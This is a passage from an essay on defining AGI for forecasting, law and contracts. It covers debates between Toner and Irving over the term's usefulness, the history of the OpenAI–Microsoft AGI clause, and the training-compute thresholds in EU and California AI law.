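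Aguilera Briones proposes that public institutions should be able to contest, certify and revise the definitions their countries import from foreign companies. A government could abuse this power too, for example by letting a favored national company write the definition, so Aguilera Briones wants domestic authors of definitions to face the same questions.

Aguilera Briones wants definitions that can support a public verdict and resist manipulation, but accepts that a definition meant for forecasting should be judged mainly by how well it connects to measurable trends. METR's time horizons do well by that standard but would make a poor legal definition of AGI. The main danger for a forecaster is that somebody will change the definition before the forecast comes due. The simplest protection is to write the definition down and name a judge with no stake in the answer.

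### Was the term more useful from a distance?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that people should stop using "AGI". She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, each AI system could do only one thing, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Every version of AGI was a long way off, so a vague term was useful. Today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so one listener may take "AGI" to mean a chatbot with a web browser and another may take it to mean a machine that could run civilization alone.

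She notes that serious people claimed AGI had been achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was still at least a decade away. She recommends naming the milestone that matters, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She still finds the term "superintelligence" useful despite its vagueness, because superintelligence is far enough away.

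Irving (2026) defends the older usage by comparing it to a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the destination seems to get vaguer only because the driver is getting closer. From Chicago, San Francisco and San Jose are both about 2,100 miles away and about 50 miles apart, so "the Bay Area" is imprecise by about 2 percent of the distance. Sixty miles from San Francisco, the same words leave out most of what a passenger wants to know. Irving adds that people who had dropped the term "AGI" in 2022 would have made worse forecasts.

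Toner and Irving both think the term "AGI" was useful when the technology was distant but is a poor guide as it gets closer. They disagree about 2022. Toner thinks the term had stopped being useful by then at the latest, because ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier systems were not. Irving's claim is hard to test, because nobody knows what people would have forecast without the term. It is somewhat plausible. Forecasters who considered one benchmark at a time in 2021 expected far too little progress in mathematics, and someone thinking about machines that could do almost anything might have been less surprised. But a person could also have expected broad progress and called it "broad progress" instead of "AGI".

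The comparison with a drive also works only if the destination is small. If systems meet all the common definitions of AGI within three years of one another, a forecaster in 2000 who said "around 2030" lost very little by not choosing a definition. If they meet them over forty years, the forecast was already ambiguous in 2000, though people hadn't noticed. Toner points out that smooth progress would have satisfied the definitions at about the same time, but that AI's abilities are very uneven, which is a reason to expect a wide spread. So whether the term was ever useful partly depends on how long AI will take to get from the easiest definition to the hardest, which nobody knows yet.

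### A contract that needed an answer

Unlike most people, OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree on whether AGI had arrived, because for years their partnership depended on it. Willison (2026) follows the changes to their agreement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an earlier date for AGI and Microsoft from a later one.

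OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but two companies with opposite interests could argue for years over what counts as "most economically valuable work". In December 2024, reporters described documents with a different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profit, so this definition was much clearer, but it was a poor definition of AGI. A popular but fairly simple product might earn $100 billion from advertising, while a brilliant system that OpenAI used only for its own research might earn nothing. The test also wasn't completely clear. If a system only had to be able to generate the money, the two companies would have needed to agree on a forecast of future profits.

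In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. A panel solves the clarity problem in one sense, because the clairvoyant could say how its members would vote. But forecasters then have to predict the experts' opinions, and the experts still have to choose a definition.

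The companies dropped the idea six months later. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and Brockman said much the same in September when he explained that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. If he had welcomed journalists to the AGI era a year earlier, he might have started a dispute worth billions of dollars.

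The history is good evidence that "AGI" is a bad term for a contract, but weaker evidence about forecasting. The companies had money at stake and reasons to exploit every ambiguity, whereas two forecasters who want to learn from each other can usually agree on what they meant. But forecasters can often do what the companies eventually did and replace "when AGI arrives" with a date or an amount of money.

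### Laws that count operations

Legislators have faced a similar problem in trying to regulate the most capable AI systems without defining intelligence. Several have set thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold for "frontier" models ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

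Engineers can estimate the number of operations before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly six times the number of adjustable weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the stricter rules apply.

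This nearly passes the clarity test, although lawyers can still dispute whether to count failed training runs or the work of another model that wrote some of the training data. It also gives regulators a warning before the system exists, just as London's rules applied to thatched roofs before a fire started.

The weakness is that computation measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Suppose developers learn each year to get the same performance from a third of the computation. A model that would have needed 10²⁵ operations will need only about 10²⁴ two years later, and the rules will not cover it although it is just as capable. Computation also doesn't distinguish a model that can help someone attack a power grid from one that has learned mostly to translate novels. The European law partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold or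 add a smaller model to the list, and by letting a developer argue that a larger one is not dangerous. In those cases officials have to look at what the model can do and cannot rely on the number of operations alone.
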